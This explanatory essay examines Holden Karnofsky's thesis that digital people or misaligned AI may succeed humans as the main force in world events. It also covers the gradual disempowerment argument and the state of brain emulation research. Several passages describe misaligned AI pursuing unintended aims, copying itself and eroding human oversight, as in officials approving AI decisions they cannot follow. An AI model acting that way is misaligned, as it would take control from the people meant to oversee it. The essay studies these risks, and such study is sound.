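# Digital people and misaligned AI as successors to human-led history

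## Where the idea of a successor to human-led history comes from

Throughout recorded history, human decisions and work have mostly determined what happens in the world. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that this could end within the century. In *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes, he claimed that people now living may develop technologies after which "humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events", and that whatever leads next may found highly stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He named two possible successors: digital people, meaning detailed computer simulations of specific human minds, and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues objectives its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests.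 He thought it very unclear whether the change would be good or bad, but wanted readers to see that it could go many ways and that people alive today might influence the outcome.

Karnofsky said in a short summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, that almost none of these ideas were original to him. He traced much of his thinking to discussions with the researchers Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (who now heads the AI company Anthropic), and to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His picture of digital people owes a good deal to *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson tried to predict what a society of uploaded minds would be like. Karnofsky's own contribution was mostly to combine these ideas. He explained in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that Open Philanthropy was making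 very large decisions about money and talent based on this hypothesis, yet he could not point a sceptic to any one place where somebody had written the argument down.

### The diagram and its terms

A diagram that recurs throughout the essays starts with today's world, moves to transformative AI, and then splits into three branches: a world of digital people, a world run by misaligned AI, and a world run by "something else". All three lead to a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation, because Karnofsky thought there was a good chance of stability and expansion whoever was in charge. The branches would differ in who lives in that civilisation and what they value.

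Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, defined transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". His precedents were the Industrial Revolution, the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans. He concentrated on one kind of transformative AI, which he called PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is a single AI system or a collection of systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He pictured it emerging from many commercial systems rather than one grand project. Some would write papers, some would design manufacturing processes, some would check the work of others and some would manage the rest, until together they could do all the research work that had once required a person.

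Karnofsky chose this definition partly to avoid the dispute over "artificial general intelligence". He argues that a system that could automate research would be enough, even if it couldn't do many other things humans do.

### The growth loop

The case for expecting automated research to displace humans from the lead depends on an argument about economic growth. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* introduces it with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever walks into it. Standard economic models treat total output as a function of labour, capital (machines, energy and almost everything else that is not labour) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital yields. Population affects output in two ways, since people do the work and also have the ideas that raise productivity. If extra output allows more people to live, those people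 have more ideas, which raise output further and support a still larger population.

His cartoon version starts with two people living on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so it rises to eight units and feeds eight people. Those eight people have eight ideas. The easy ideas are gone, so each new one multiplies the harvest by only 1.5, but together they raise it from eight units to about 205. Growth will still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, as long as the population grows faster than the difficulty does.

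His second example makes the acceleration easier to measure. It starts with 100 people who each produce one unit a year. Every ten units of output are enough to make one more copy of a person. The 100 people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5 per cent, and the number of ideas grows in proportion to the population. The economy develops as follows, compared with one in which the population stays at 100.

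| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth on previous year | Total output with 100 people throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 | 15.5% | 105 |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 135 | 16.6% | 110 |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 159 | 17.8% | 116 |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 19.3% | 122 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 32.9% | 155 |

Output grows by a constant 5 per cent a year if the population is fixed, but the growth rate itself rises if people can be copied, because each year's larger output supports more people, who then have more ideas. Karnofsky found that his own version soon produced numbers too large for the spreadsheet because population responded to output. A version in which the population grew at a steady exponential rate ran for about a thousand years without this problem.

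On this account, for most of history extra output led to a larger population, which in turn produced more output. This loop broke with the demographic transition a couple of hundred years ago, when parents who grew richer began to have fewer children. Extra output then made people wealthier without making them more numerous. Growth since then has been fast by historical standards but roughly constant, with the world economy doubling every few decades.

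Copyable minds would let economic output produce more researchers again. Raising a child to become a researcher takes about two decades of time and money, whereas a copy starts work with everything the original knows. Karnofsky guessed that an economy with the Duplicator could double every year or even every month until it ran into physical limits. He argued in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* that digital people could have an even larger effect, since they could run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a biological brain. A digital person stuck on a problem could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches, then keep and multiply the one that did best. AI systems could create the same feedback loop if they can do research as well as people can. Economic output would pay for computers to run more AI systems, and those systems would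 come up with more ideas, including ways to make AI systems more cheaply.

The historical evidence for this is weaker than the theory. In an appendix on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the long-run data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with gradual acceleration and acknowledged a continuing debate. The main rival account divides history into separate phases (before agriculture, after agriculture, after industry), each with its own growth rate. Karnofsky replied that a still faster phase could follow the present one. In 2000, Hanson had extrapolated the sequence to a possible next phase in which the economy doubles in about two weeks or less. But Karnofsky also granted that nobody has strong reasons to expect the phases to follow a regular pattern, and three data points are few to extrapolate from. The past shows at most that large jumps in the growth rate can happen. The prediction of another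 jump has to come from the model, which predicts one only if AI can take over every human step in the loop, or very nearly every step.

### One technology, two successors

PASTA comes before both digital people and misaligned AI because it could lead to either. Nobody today knows how to make a digital person, but automated research might find out quickly, for instance by simulating neuroscience experiments or by learning far more from each real one. It might instead find some other way to create what Karnofsky called "digital descendants" of humanity.

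Misaligned AI would not need that further invention, since the AI could be PASTA itself. As Karnofsky described it, developers train modern AI systems largely by trial and error. They reward good results and let the system's internal connections adjust, and afterwards they can read very little of its reasoning from the numbers inside. A system trained this way may be excellent at research and also have aims that nobody intended or noticed. The growth loop would then multiply minds with those aims. A mistake that would be tolerable in one system becomes much more serious when that system can copy itself and improve its own design.

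Karnofsky called the two candidates "two salient possibilities" after remarking that a world with PASTA is hard to predict, so they should not be read as a complete list. His description of the second was also broader than the label "misaligned AI" suggests. It covered any technology capable of wiping humans out, such as engineered pathogens or robot armies, and he allowed that people might use it for their own purposes as well as at the prompting of an AI. The diagram has no separate branch for that kind of human misuse, or for another case he raised in the same essay, a conflict among several PASTA systems with different goals, some of them partly under human control. He also meant digital people as an illustration, and expected similar consequences from any technology that allowed both the duplication of human minds and extreme control over what those minds experience.

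### What "most important century" means

In an appendix on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gave the phrase "most important century" two meanings. The first is that this century is the most important of all time for humanity, because it brings the transition to a world that humans no longer lead and is their best chance to influence how that happens. The most important century could differ for other species. For chimpanzees, he suggested, it may have been an earlier one, perhaps when humans were starting to emerge. The second meaning is that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. That requires lock-in, meaning that whoever leads next would have to keep key features of their civilisation, such as its rulers or its values, unchanged for an extremely long time. Enough of this lock-in would have to happen before 2100.

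He put the chance of the first at 50 per cent or more, and of the second at 25 per cent or more, assuming something like PASTA arrives this century. He thought the chance of that was about two in three, so the overall chances are at least one in three and one in six. He did not mean any of these figures to be precise.

If lock-in turns out to be impossible, only the first meaning still applies. Karnofsky considered this case in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century"* and concluded that humans would still face their last chance to shape the handover to something very unlike themselves, with billions of years of unpredictable events to follow. He thought the first meaning alone was enough to preserve most of what he wanted to say. That seems a little generous, because a last chance to shape the handover matters more the longer its effects last, and without lock-in there is no particular reason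 to expect them to last long.

### The objection that the definitions are vague

Several readers complained that they could not tell exactly what Karnofsky was claiming. In his definition of transformative AI, the phrase "qualitatively different future" provides no test, and the comparison with the Industrial Revolution helps less than it might seem to. One critic reckoned that the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. On those figures, somebody could argue that ordinary software has already helped bring about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The definition of PASTA is similarly vague, because it includes speeding up science but doesn't specify by how much. If the automated share of research rose from 90 to 99 per cent over many years, growth might continue at a familiar pace. Another critic objected to the title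 because Karnofsky never gave a measure of importance for comparing centuries and mixed his criteria with his arguments that this century meets them.

Karnofsky accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that "transformative AI" was a vague term, and not one he would give professional forecasters to score, but he knew of no better way to refer to what he had in mind. He said he believed PASTA would bring the dramatic speed-up, but conceded that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven by what he had written.

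Karnofsky concedes more in his two posts on the weak points of the series, and the more damaging concession is about automation. If AI could do 99 per cent of what research requires, the remaining 1 per cent could still hold back everything else, making growth far slower than the loop implies. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them and then have to wait for regulators. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky called this worry "about right as stated" and admitted that he had not spelled out how AI could automate each activity. He answered that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since those can supply the energy, materials and computing power for more of themselves. This narrows what he has to show, but he still hasn't demonstrated that any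 of these industries can run without people.

Karnofsky was blunter about lock-in. He wrote that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and, unlike his forecasts of when AI would arrive, had no in-depth technical report behind it.

Much of the vagueness matters little to the narrower idea that something may succeed humans. That idea does not require anyone to rank centuries, and it could be true even if the change took much longer than Karnofsky expected. It does need a clear definition of "main force in world events", and he offered only a rough one: humans as we know them would no longer exist, or would be a very small part of the population. But a group's share of the population may not match its power. Humans might be a small minority that owns and directs an enormous population of AI systems, or a majority that has left every important decision to machines.

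## What it means for humans to stop being the main force in world events

Karnofsky's phrase covers at least three ways of leading. People can lead by doing most of the work, including research, fighting and administration as well as ordinary labour. They can hold formal power, meaning the offices, votes and property titles that entitle somebody to decide. Or they can steer, meaning that what happens depends on what they want. A rough test for steering is whether the outcome would change if people wanted something different.

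Individuals have often had one of these without the others. A slave works without making decisions, for example, and a constitutional monarch signs laws that other people chose. The three have never fully separated for humanity as a whole, because nothing else on Earth could run a ministry or a laboratory, but advanced AI and digital people could separate them.

### Four test cases

| Case | Who does the work | Who holds formal power | Who steers |
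|---|---|---|---|
| Humans own an economy run by obedient AIs | AIs | Human owners | Human owners, if they understand enough to give instructions |
| Officials approve AI decisions they cannot follow | AIs | Human officials | Mostly the AIs |
| A ruler governs through thousands of copies of himself | The copies | The ruler | One human mind and its copies |
| AI stewards protect humans who decide nothing | AIs | AIs | AIs, perhaps guided by human values |

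In the economy of obedient AIs, humans still lead, because the AIs would build more hospitals and fewer ships if the owners wanted that. But the owners might be a few hundred people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and notes that the scale doesn't specify how people share that influence. A world with very few owners could score well even if almost everybody else had no say.

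The officials have legal power but may not control what happens. They could keep some control without understanding the AI's decisions, as patients do when they agree to operations they couldn't perform or even describe. Patients can see whether other patients recover, ask a second surgeon, or refuse. The officials lose that control if the AI that makes the decisions is also their only source on how the decisions turned out, or if refusing would do so much harm that nobody does it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts something like this in armed forces, where commanders replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper systems, and operations then become too complex for meaningful oversight. The paper adds that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether AI weapons would leave room for a person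 to disobey. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further and denies that people could control a superhuman system they can neither understand nor predict. That seems too strong for officials who can still stop the machine by refusing, because a veto is a crude form of control, but they no longer lead if the veto stops working.

If a ruler and his digital copies are in charge, a single human leads world events rather than humanity as a whole. It is harder to say whether a human still leads if the original dies and the copies stay in power. By Karnofsky's phrase "humans as we know them", the copies are something new, although their aims began as a human's. The answer makes no difference to the ruler's subjects, who have lost the lead in every sense either way.

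People under AI stewards do not lead, however well they live, but the stewards might still do exactly what those people would have chosen. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that even a good future probably ends with most decisions handed to AI, as long as humans would approve if asked. Events would then still reflect human values, although no human would be directing them. Much depends on whether people can take the power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as both the loss of influence and the lack of any realistic way to restore it. Stewards whom people can dismiss are closer to very capable employees. If nobody can dismiss them, only the generation that appointed them had a choice, and its descendants live with the result.

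### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The owners in the first case may be less secure than they look. The best-known argument for this is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote. The paper argues in six steps that humans could lose their influence through ordinary competition, without any AI seizing power.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
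2. Two things keep them in line. People control them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human participation, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment.
3. AI that replaces human labour and thinking removes the dependence. It weakens explicit control as well, because a strike or a boycott achieves little when nobody relies on the strikers' work or the boycotters' money.
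4. These systems already reward some things that people don't want, and AI would pursue the same rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Wealth buys political influence and shapes culture, and culture changes what voters and consumers will accept.
6. The combined loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if humans survive it.

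Duvenaud illustrates the fourth step with clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor, but a producer who makes something better loses the audience. Giving every viewer and producer a perfectly obedient AI would not change that incentive.

In the economy, the obvious reply to the third step is comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepts that this implies some wage at which hiring a human pays. But employers must also pay to supervise people and correct their mistakes, and he points out that firms wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. People could also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026),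 a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, important work could gradually stop serving what people care about while people are still nominally doing it.

For states, Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia, which began educating its population in the 1700s because armies of musketeers fought better than knights and untrained peasants. The elite resisted, but military competition left them little choice. If states gave people education and rights because they needed those people, the process might reverse once the need disappeared. Soldiers also protect against coups at present, since a would-be dictator has to persuade many of them to go along, which would not be necessary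 for someone who controlled the software of a robot army.

Oil states offer a partial test of how governments act when they depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI capital with "rentier states", which live on oil income and so have less reason to attend to their citizens. The paper overstates the parallel when it describes most Saudis and Omanis as living in abject poverty. Duvenaud more plausibly describes Saudi Arabia as having a comfortable class with make-work jobs and very little political freedom. He also mentions an exception, Norway, which shared its oil wealth because it already had a strong democracy. Norway suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But Norway still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it cannot show what a state would do if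 it needed none of them.

The cultural part of the argument is the least developed. Duvenaud argues that in the past, groups with ruinous customs tended to shrink or adopt better ones. AI systems that exchange ideas mostly with each other could develop customs that spread well even though they are bad for humans. His example from 2025 is weak. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model, users who had grown attached to it protested until the company relented. Duvenaud conceded that this was not disempowerment, since people wanted the model and got it. The example shows only that some people will campaign for an AI to receive resources.

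### Objections and replies

Duvenaud doubts that owning the AIs would guarantee humans the profits. He compares human owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Owners who neither produce anything nor understand the economy depend on others continuing to respect their property rights. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep some small share forever, and a small share of an economy thousands of times larger than today's could make everybody rich. That would be a good reason to worry less about poverty, but it doesn't show that humans would still lead, since they could be living on an allowance from a system they don't direct.

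Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups might use AI to seize power, objected to the cultural part. According to Wiblin, he argued that AI will keep producing culture for humans as long as humans are the big spenders. Duvenaud agreed that this market would exist but expected it to be tiny compared with the activity among machines. If Duvenaud is right, culture goes wrong mainly because humans have already lost their economic power. The fifth step then adds less to the argument, since culture looks more like a consequence of the economic loss than a separate cause of it.

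A more hopeful objection is that obedient AIs would foresee all this and warn the people they serve. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but says it is unclear whether better advice would outweigh stronger competition. He points out that people can foresee a disaster and still fail to act together, as in the lead-up to a world war. He adds that governments may not allow citizens to have AIs that are really on their side, because such an AI could organise very effective protests.

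The systems can correct one another, as when states regulate companies or voters discipline states. These checks work when at least one system still answers to people, but AI could weaken human influence over all the systems during the same period. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also runs in the other direction, so a company can use its wealth to change the regulations.

How much pressure competition would put on governments is unsettled. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would force leaders to take freedoms away from people who still had wealth and could still make trouble. Duvenaud reported a disagreement that arose from a conference he had helped organise. Some research finds that arms races take money from welfare, while a reply uses a game-theory model in which two rival powers settle into a stable pattern and keep spending heavily on their citizens. The argument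 that competition cuts welfare is much stronger with many competitors than with two.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection, because if progress stalled while a few tasks still required people, the same bottleneck that threatens Karnofsky's growth loop would give those people bargaining power. But there might be very few of them, and they might not use that power on behalf of everyone else.

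Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80 per cent. He says the figure would fall to perhaps 5 or 10 per cent if he thought whatever flourished under competition was valuable, so most of it depends on his values and on his expectation that competition will win. He expects some gradual disempowerment followed by a faster takeover, rather than a purely gradual loss. The six steps describe something that could happen, but they are little help in estimating its probability. They do show that humans could stop leading even if there were no digital people and no AI disobeyed its operator.

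### Whether humans ever chose their future

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has questioned whether humans have much control over the future to lose. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, widespread slavery and new diseases should follow, and nobody chose the modern world either. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong or societies drift at random, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

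Garfinkel thinks the worry should be more specific, and suggests three versions. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future for the first time, by coordinating and then making some things permanent. He illustrates the first version with the film *The Matrix*, where people may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but far less over their own lives. None of the three requires misaligned AI. Humanity might miss its chance to coordinate much as it did with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed because of politics and not because of the bomb's design.

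One answer in the discussion below his post is that humanity could lose the potential for control without ever having had control. Another is that human biology strongly favours certain values, which AI systems need not share. All past change depended on human minds. Nobody chose agriculture, but people had to plant the crops, and a way of life that left too few of them alive or willing to continue could not last. Duvenaud describes humans as "the fuel on which civilisation runs". Because societies needed people, they could go largely unsteered without leaving them behind.

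Societies' dependence on people has done more to protect people's survival than their freedom. Slave societies, for example, needed their slaves and lasted for centuries. Humans have had little collective choice, but they still have something to lose, and Garfinkel's examples don't show otherwise. Every society has had to work with human wants and limits, a constraint that AI could remove.

Comparing digital people with misaligned AI therefore requires a modest form of the third sense of leading, in which the main force in world events is the kind of mind whose wants and choices outcomes mostly depend on, whether or not anybody planned those outcomes. In this sense the two candidates differ, because outcomes would depend on minds that began as copies of human ones if digital people led, and on aims that no human intended if misaligned AI did. Who does the work doesn't distinguish them, because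 either would do most of it, as would obedient AIs with human owners. Formal power is a poor guide because humans could keep their titles in every case. Gradual disempowerment might leave no kind of mind in the lead, with competition producing results that neither humans nor AIs want. That possibility belongs in the "something else" branch of Karnofsky's diagram.

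## Digital people: what they are and how they would come to run things

A digital person is a detailed computer simulation of a specific human mind, living in a virtual environment or acting through machines. In *Digital People FAQ*, a companion to his 2021 essays, Karnofsky illustrates the idea with a 1997 video game character based on the American footballer Jerry Rice. The character runs, catches and takes tackles roughly as Rice did. Designers could keep improving it until it gave interviews, joked with its virtual children and filed its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would. By then, Karnofsky says, its mind would work just like Rice's. Such a person could do most remote work without a body, using a virtual office with a screen, a keyboard and a phone line.

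Behaviour alone is a loose test, because a program can imitate somebody without working like them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the causes inside the original, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a chatbot trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Karnofsky's digital people are emulations in this sense.

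An AI built from scratch also has no original whose responses it ought to match. An edited or enhanced copy has one but may no longer resemble it. Even an unedited copy drifts from its original as the two have different experiences, so there is no sharp line between edited and unedited copies. Still, experience changes a copy in ways it could also have changed the original, whereas an editor could remove boredom or install a new loyalty.

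Karnofsky uses the term more broadly. He thinks digital people may soon be quite unlike today's humans, and he would include any digital being with a person's moral standing and at least human-level skill, even if nobody copied it from a brain. The narrower meaning is better for comparing digital people with misaligned AI, because only a copy of a particular human starts out with that human's aims.

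### From a brain to a running model

The most discussed way to make a digital person is whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it roughly as follows.

1. Researchers record the living brain, using electrodes or dyes that glow when neurons are active. The recordings show how neurons respond, and later provide something to check the model against.
2. After death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron through the stack and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.
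3. Modellers turn each neuron into equations. A common simple version adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. More elaborate versions follow the flow of ions along each branch. The model also needs rules for how synapses change with learning.
4. The model runs on a computer, connected to a simulated or robotic body in an environment that responds to what it does.

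The second stage destroys the brain. In one of Karnofsky's illustrations, digital people exchange emails with the biological people they came from, which would require a way of scanning that leaves the brain intact.

Karnofsky expects the neuroscience to be the hard part. He thinks a simple virtual body would be enough, provided it allowed talking, reading and typing. One reader of an essay on the subject by the philosopher Robert Long disagreed, arguing that a person suddenly confined to a crude body and coarse sensations might go insane.

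Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, it might also need hormones, the supporting cells called glia, and neuropeptides, small molecules that alter how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an experimental question, and researchers can currently test it only in small animals.

### What researchers have mapped and simulated

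The report by Zanichelli and colleagues and its web overview, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give most of the figures below.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from several animals; about 6,200 synapses | 136 detailed neurons driving a body that zigzags towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete; over 50 million synapses in the brain | Whole brain in simplified form |
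| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain: 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain: about 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons, run to test hardware |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but no model yet reproduces everything the worm does, partly because a wiring map leaves out some signals. When one group stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from what the map implied, because some chemicals pass between neurons without using synapses. Neuropeptides can travel this way, and no existing simulation of the worm includes them. Individual worms also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic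 connections. Nobody knows how much these differences matter, but an average map of the species may not be enough to copy a specific individual.

Models of the fly's brain are further along. In 2024 Philip Shiu, one of the report's co-authors, and his colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with more than 127,400 neurons. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, and 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experimental results. The model left out electrical synapses, and its neurons stayed silent until stimulated.

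In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) describes how the demonstration worked. Contact with virtual dust or sugar stimulated the model's sensory neurons. Eon then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom", which were carried out by a body model that could already walk and groom. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledged in its blog post that the work did not prove that wiring alone could produce everything a fly does. *The digital sphinx* makes the same criticism with an example. Its reviewers at the journal *eLife* describe a plainly absurd combination of brain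 and body that still behaved convincingly after training.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a better test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). Their model includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's lacked. It has 35.7 million synapses and 172,433 cells counted as neurons, though the map labels 6,404 of those cells as something else. They put the network in a virtual body without training it, and it found 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine walled arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the same number for each neuron, it found 18 per cent. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the virtual fly found 2 per cent. So the wiring contributed to the behaviour, which Eon's video could not establish.

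The model is still some way from a complete fly. Only seven of the 15 pathways that Minnick and colleagues tested outside the body met their criteria, which were based on the living animal. The signal for an escape jump did not reach the leg muscle's neuron until they added, by hand, an electrical connection missing from the map. An odour activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells for learning, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To fix this, they cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. A built-in rule converted leg signals into forward steps, so they could not tell whether the model's command for walking backwards worked.

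Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle at this size. *FPGAFly* (2026) reports fitting a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one chip. Mice are far harder to emulate. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that electron microscopy of a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the tracing errors by hand another $7–21 billion. Newer software makes far fewer errors. Recording the activity of a mouse's neurons is a harder problem, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can follow individual cells only in the outermost millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry, then rely on those predictions in mammals, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

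Emulating a human brain would require the same missing method, along with a map about 1,200 times the size of a mouse's. Reconstructing a neuron cost roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill one to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). By the web overview's estimate, running the model would take 1–3 million gigabytes of memory and about 10^19 calculations a second. Karnofsky thought that hardware available in 2021 might suffice, but his best guess was 10^15 calculations a second, ten thousand times lower. At his prices, hardware for 10^19 would cost about a billion dollars per digital person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away, while Karnofsky sees no good way to forecast it.

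### Whether they would be conscious

Karnofsky believes that sufficiently accurate simulations of humans would be conscious to the same degree as humans and for the same reasons. His first argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Somebody replaces the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals, until no biological neurons remain. In *Digital people*, Robert Long sets out the reasoning like this:

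1. Suppose the fully electronic brain is not conscious.
2. Then consciousness disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or by degrees.
3. The person could neither notice nor report the loss, because noticing and reporting would change behaviour, and the replacement leaves behaviour exactly as it was.
4. So the person's experience changed radically while they went on talking and acting normally.
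5. There is no reason to think experience and behaviour come apart in this way, so the electronic brain is probably conscious after all.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects the set-up. Neurons are living cells that do much more than pass signals along. Small molecules diffuse between them, blood flow affects them, and events inside them switch genes on and off. The usual electronic substitutes would not do all of this, so the person would behave more and more differently as the replacement went on, and the third step would fail. Godfrey-Smith does not claim that living matter has some special power to produce experience.

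Long replies that a simulation doesn't have to replace anything. A computer could also model the molecules, blood flow and glia, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is possible in principle. But the first argument doesn't apply to simulations built from scratch, because without gradual replacement there is no moment at which consciousness would have to fade.

Karnofsky's second argument has to carry the weight instead. It can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

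1. An accurate copy of a person reasons as that person does and has access to the same facts.
2. The person concludes that he is conscious, and the copy reaches the same conclusion about himself, even after seeing proof that he runs on a computer.
3. Whatever consciousness is, it causes people to say they are conscious.
4. Those statements come from the pattern of information processing in the brain, and the brain's material makes no difference to them.
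5. So anyone who accepts the person's conclusion has no good grounds for rejecting the copy's.

Long thinks this argument succeeds if the copy really is functionally equivalent. Its weakest point is the assumption that people learn of their own consciousness by a process the copy shares. A sceptic might answer that humans are directly aware of their experience, and that a copy could repeat the words without the awareness. The copy would also claim direct awareness, so the claim can't settle the question. But the sceptic has to accept the awkward consequence that humans would talk about their inner lives exactly as they do now even if they had none.

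Karnofsky expects most physicalists (philosophers who think that everything, including the mind, is physical) to agree with him, and he says he bases this on his impression of the field. Physicalists make up 56.5 per cent of philosophers in the survey he cites, but that figure does not measure agreement with his specific claim.

Both arguments also apply only to accurate copies. They wouldn't cover a simplified emulation that left out half the chemistry, which could still be good at its job and would be cheaper to run. Karnofsky points out that unconscious copies would be just as productive and would probably still determine what the galaxy looked like, though he thinks less would be at stake.

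### How copying and speed would give them the lead

Suppose a firm runs N copies of one worker, each S times faster than a human. Every year they supply N × S years of labour, so 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed do the work of 100,000 people. 100,000 copies at ordinary speed would supply the same total, but the faster copies would finish some projects sooner. Suppose a research project needs 90 years of work that a team can divide, eight years of thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and two years of waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory. The firm's copies would finish it in 2 + (8 + 90/N)/S years.

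| Workforce | Labour supplied per year | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 year | 100 years |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1,000 years | 10.1 years |
| 100,000 copies at human speed | 100,000 years | 10.0 years |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 100,000 years | 2.1 years |

Extra copies soon stop helping because they cannot shorten the thinking that has to happen in order. Running the minds faster does shorten it, but doesn't make the cells grow faster. On a purely mental project, the last team would finish in about a month. It would also need less memory than 100,000 slow copies, since memory depends mainly on the number of minds running, while the number of calculations depends on the number of minds times their speed (N × S).

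Temporary copies and adjustable speeds would make the workforce more flexible. A digital person could make a copy for one task, and the copy could then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money. Karnofsky, following Hanson, adds on Cold Takes that teams could speed up or slow down so that each part of a large project was ready exactly when the next team needed it.

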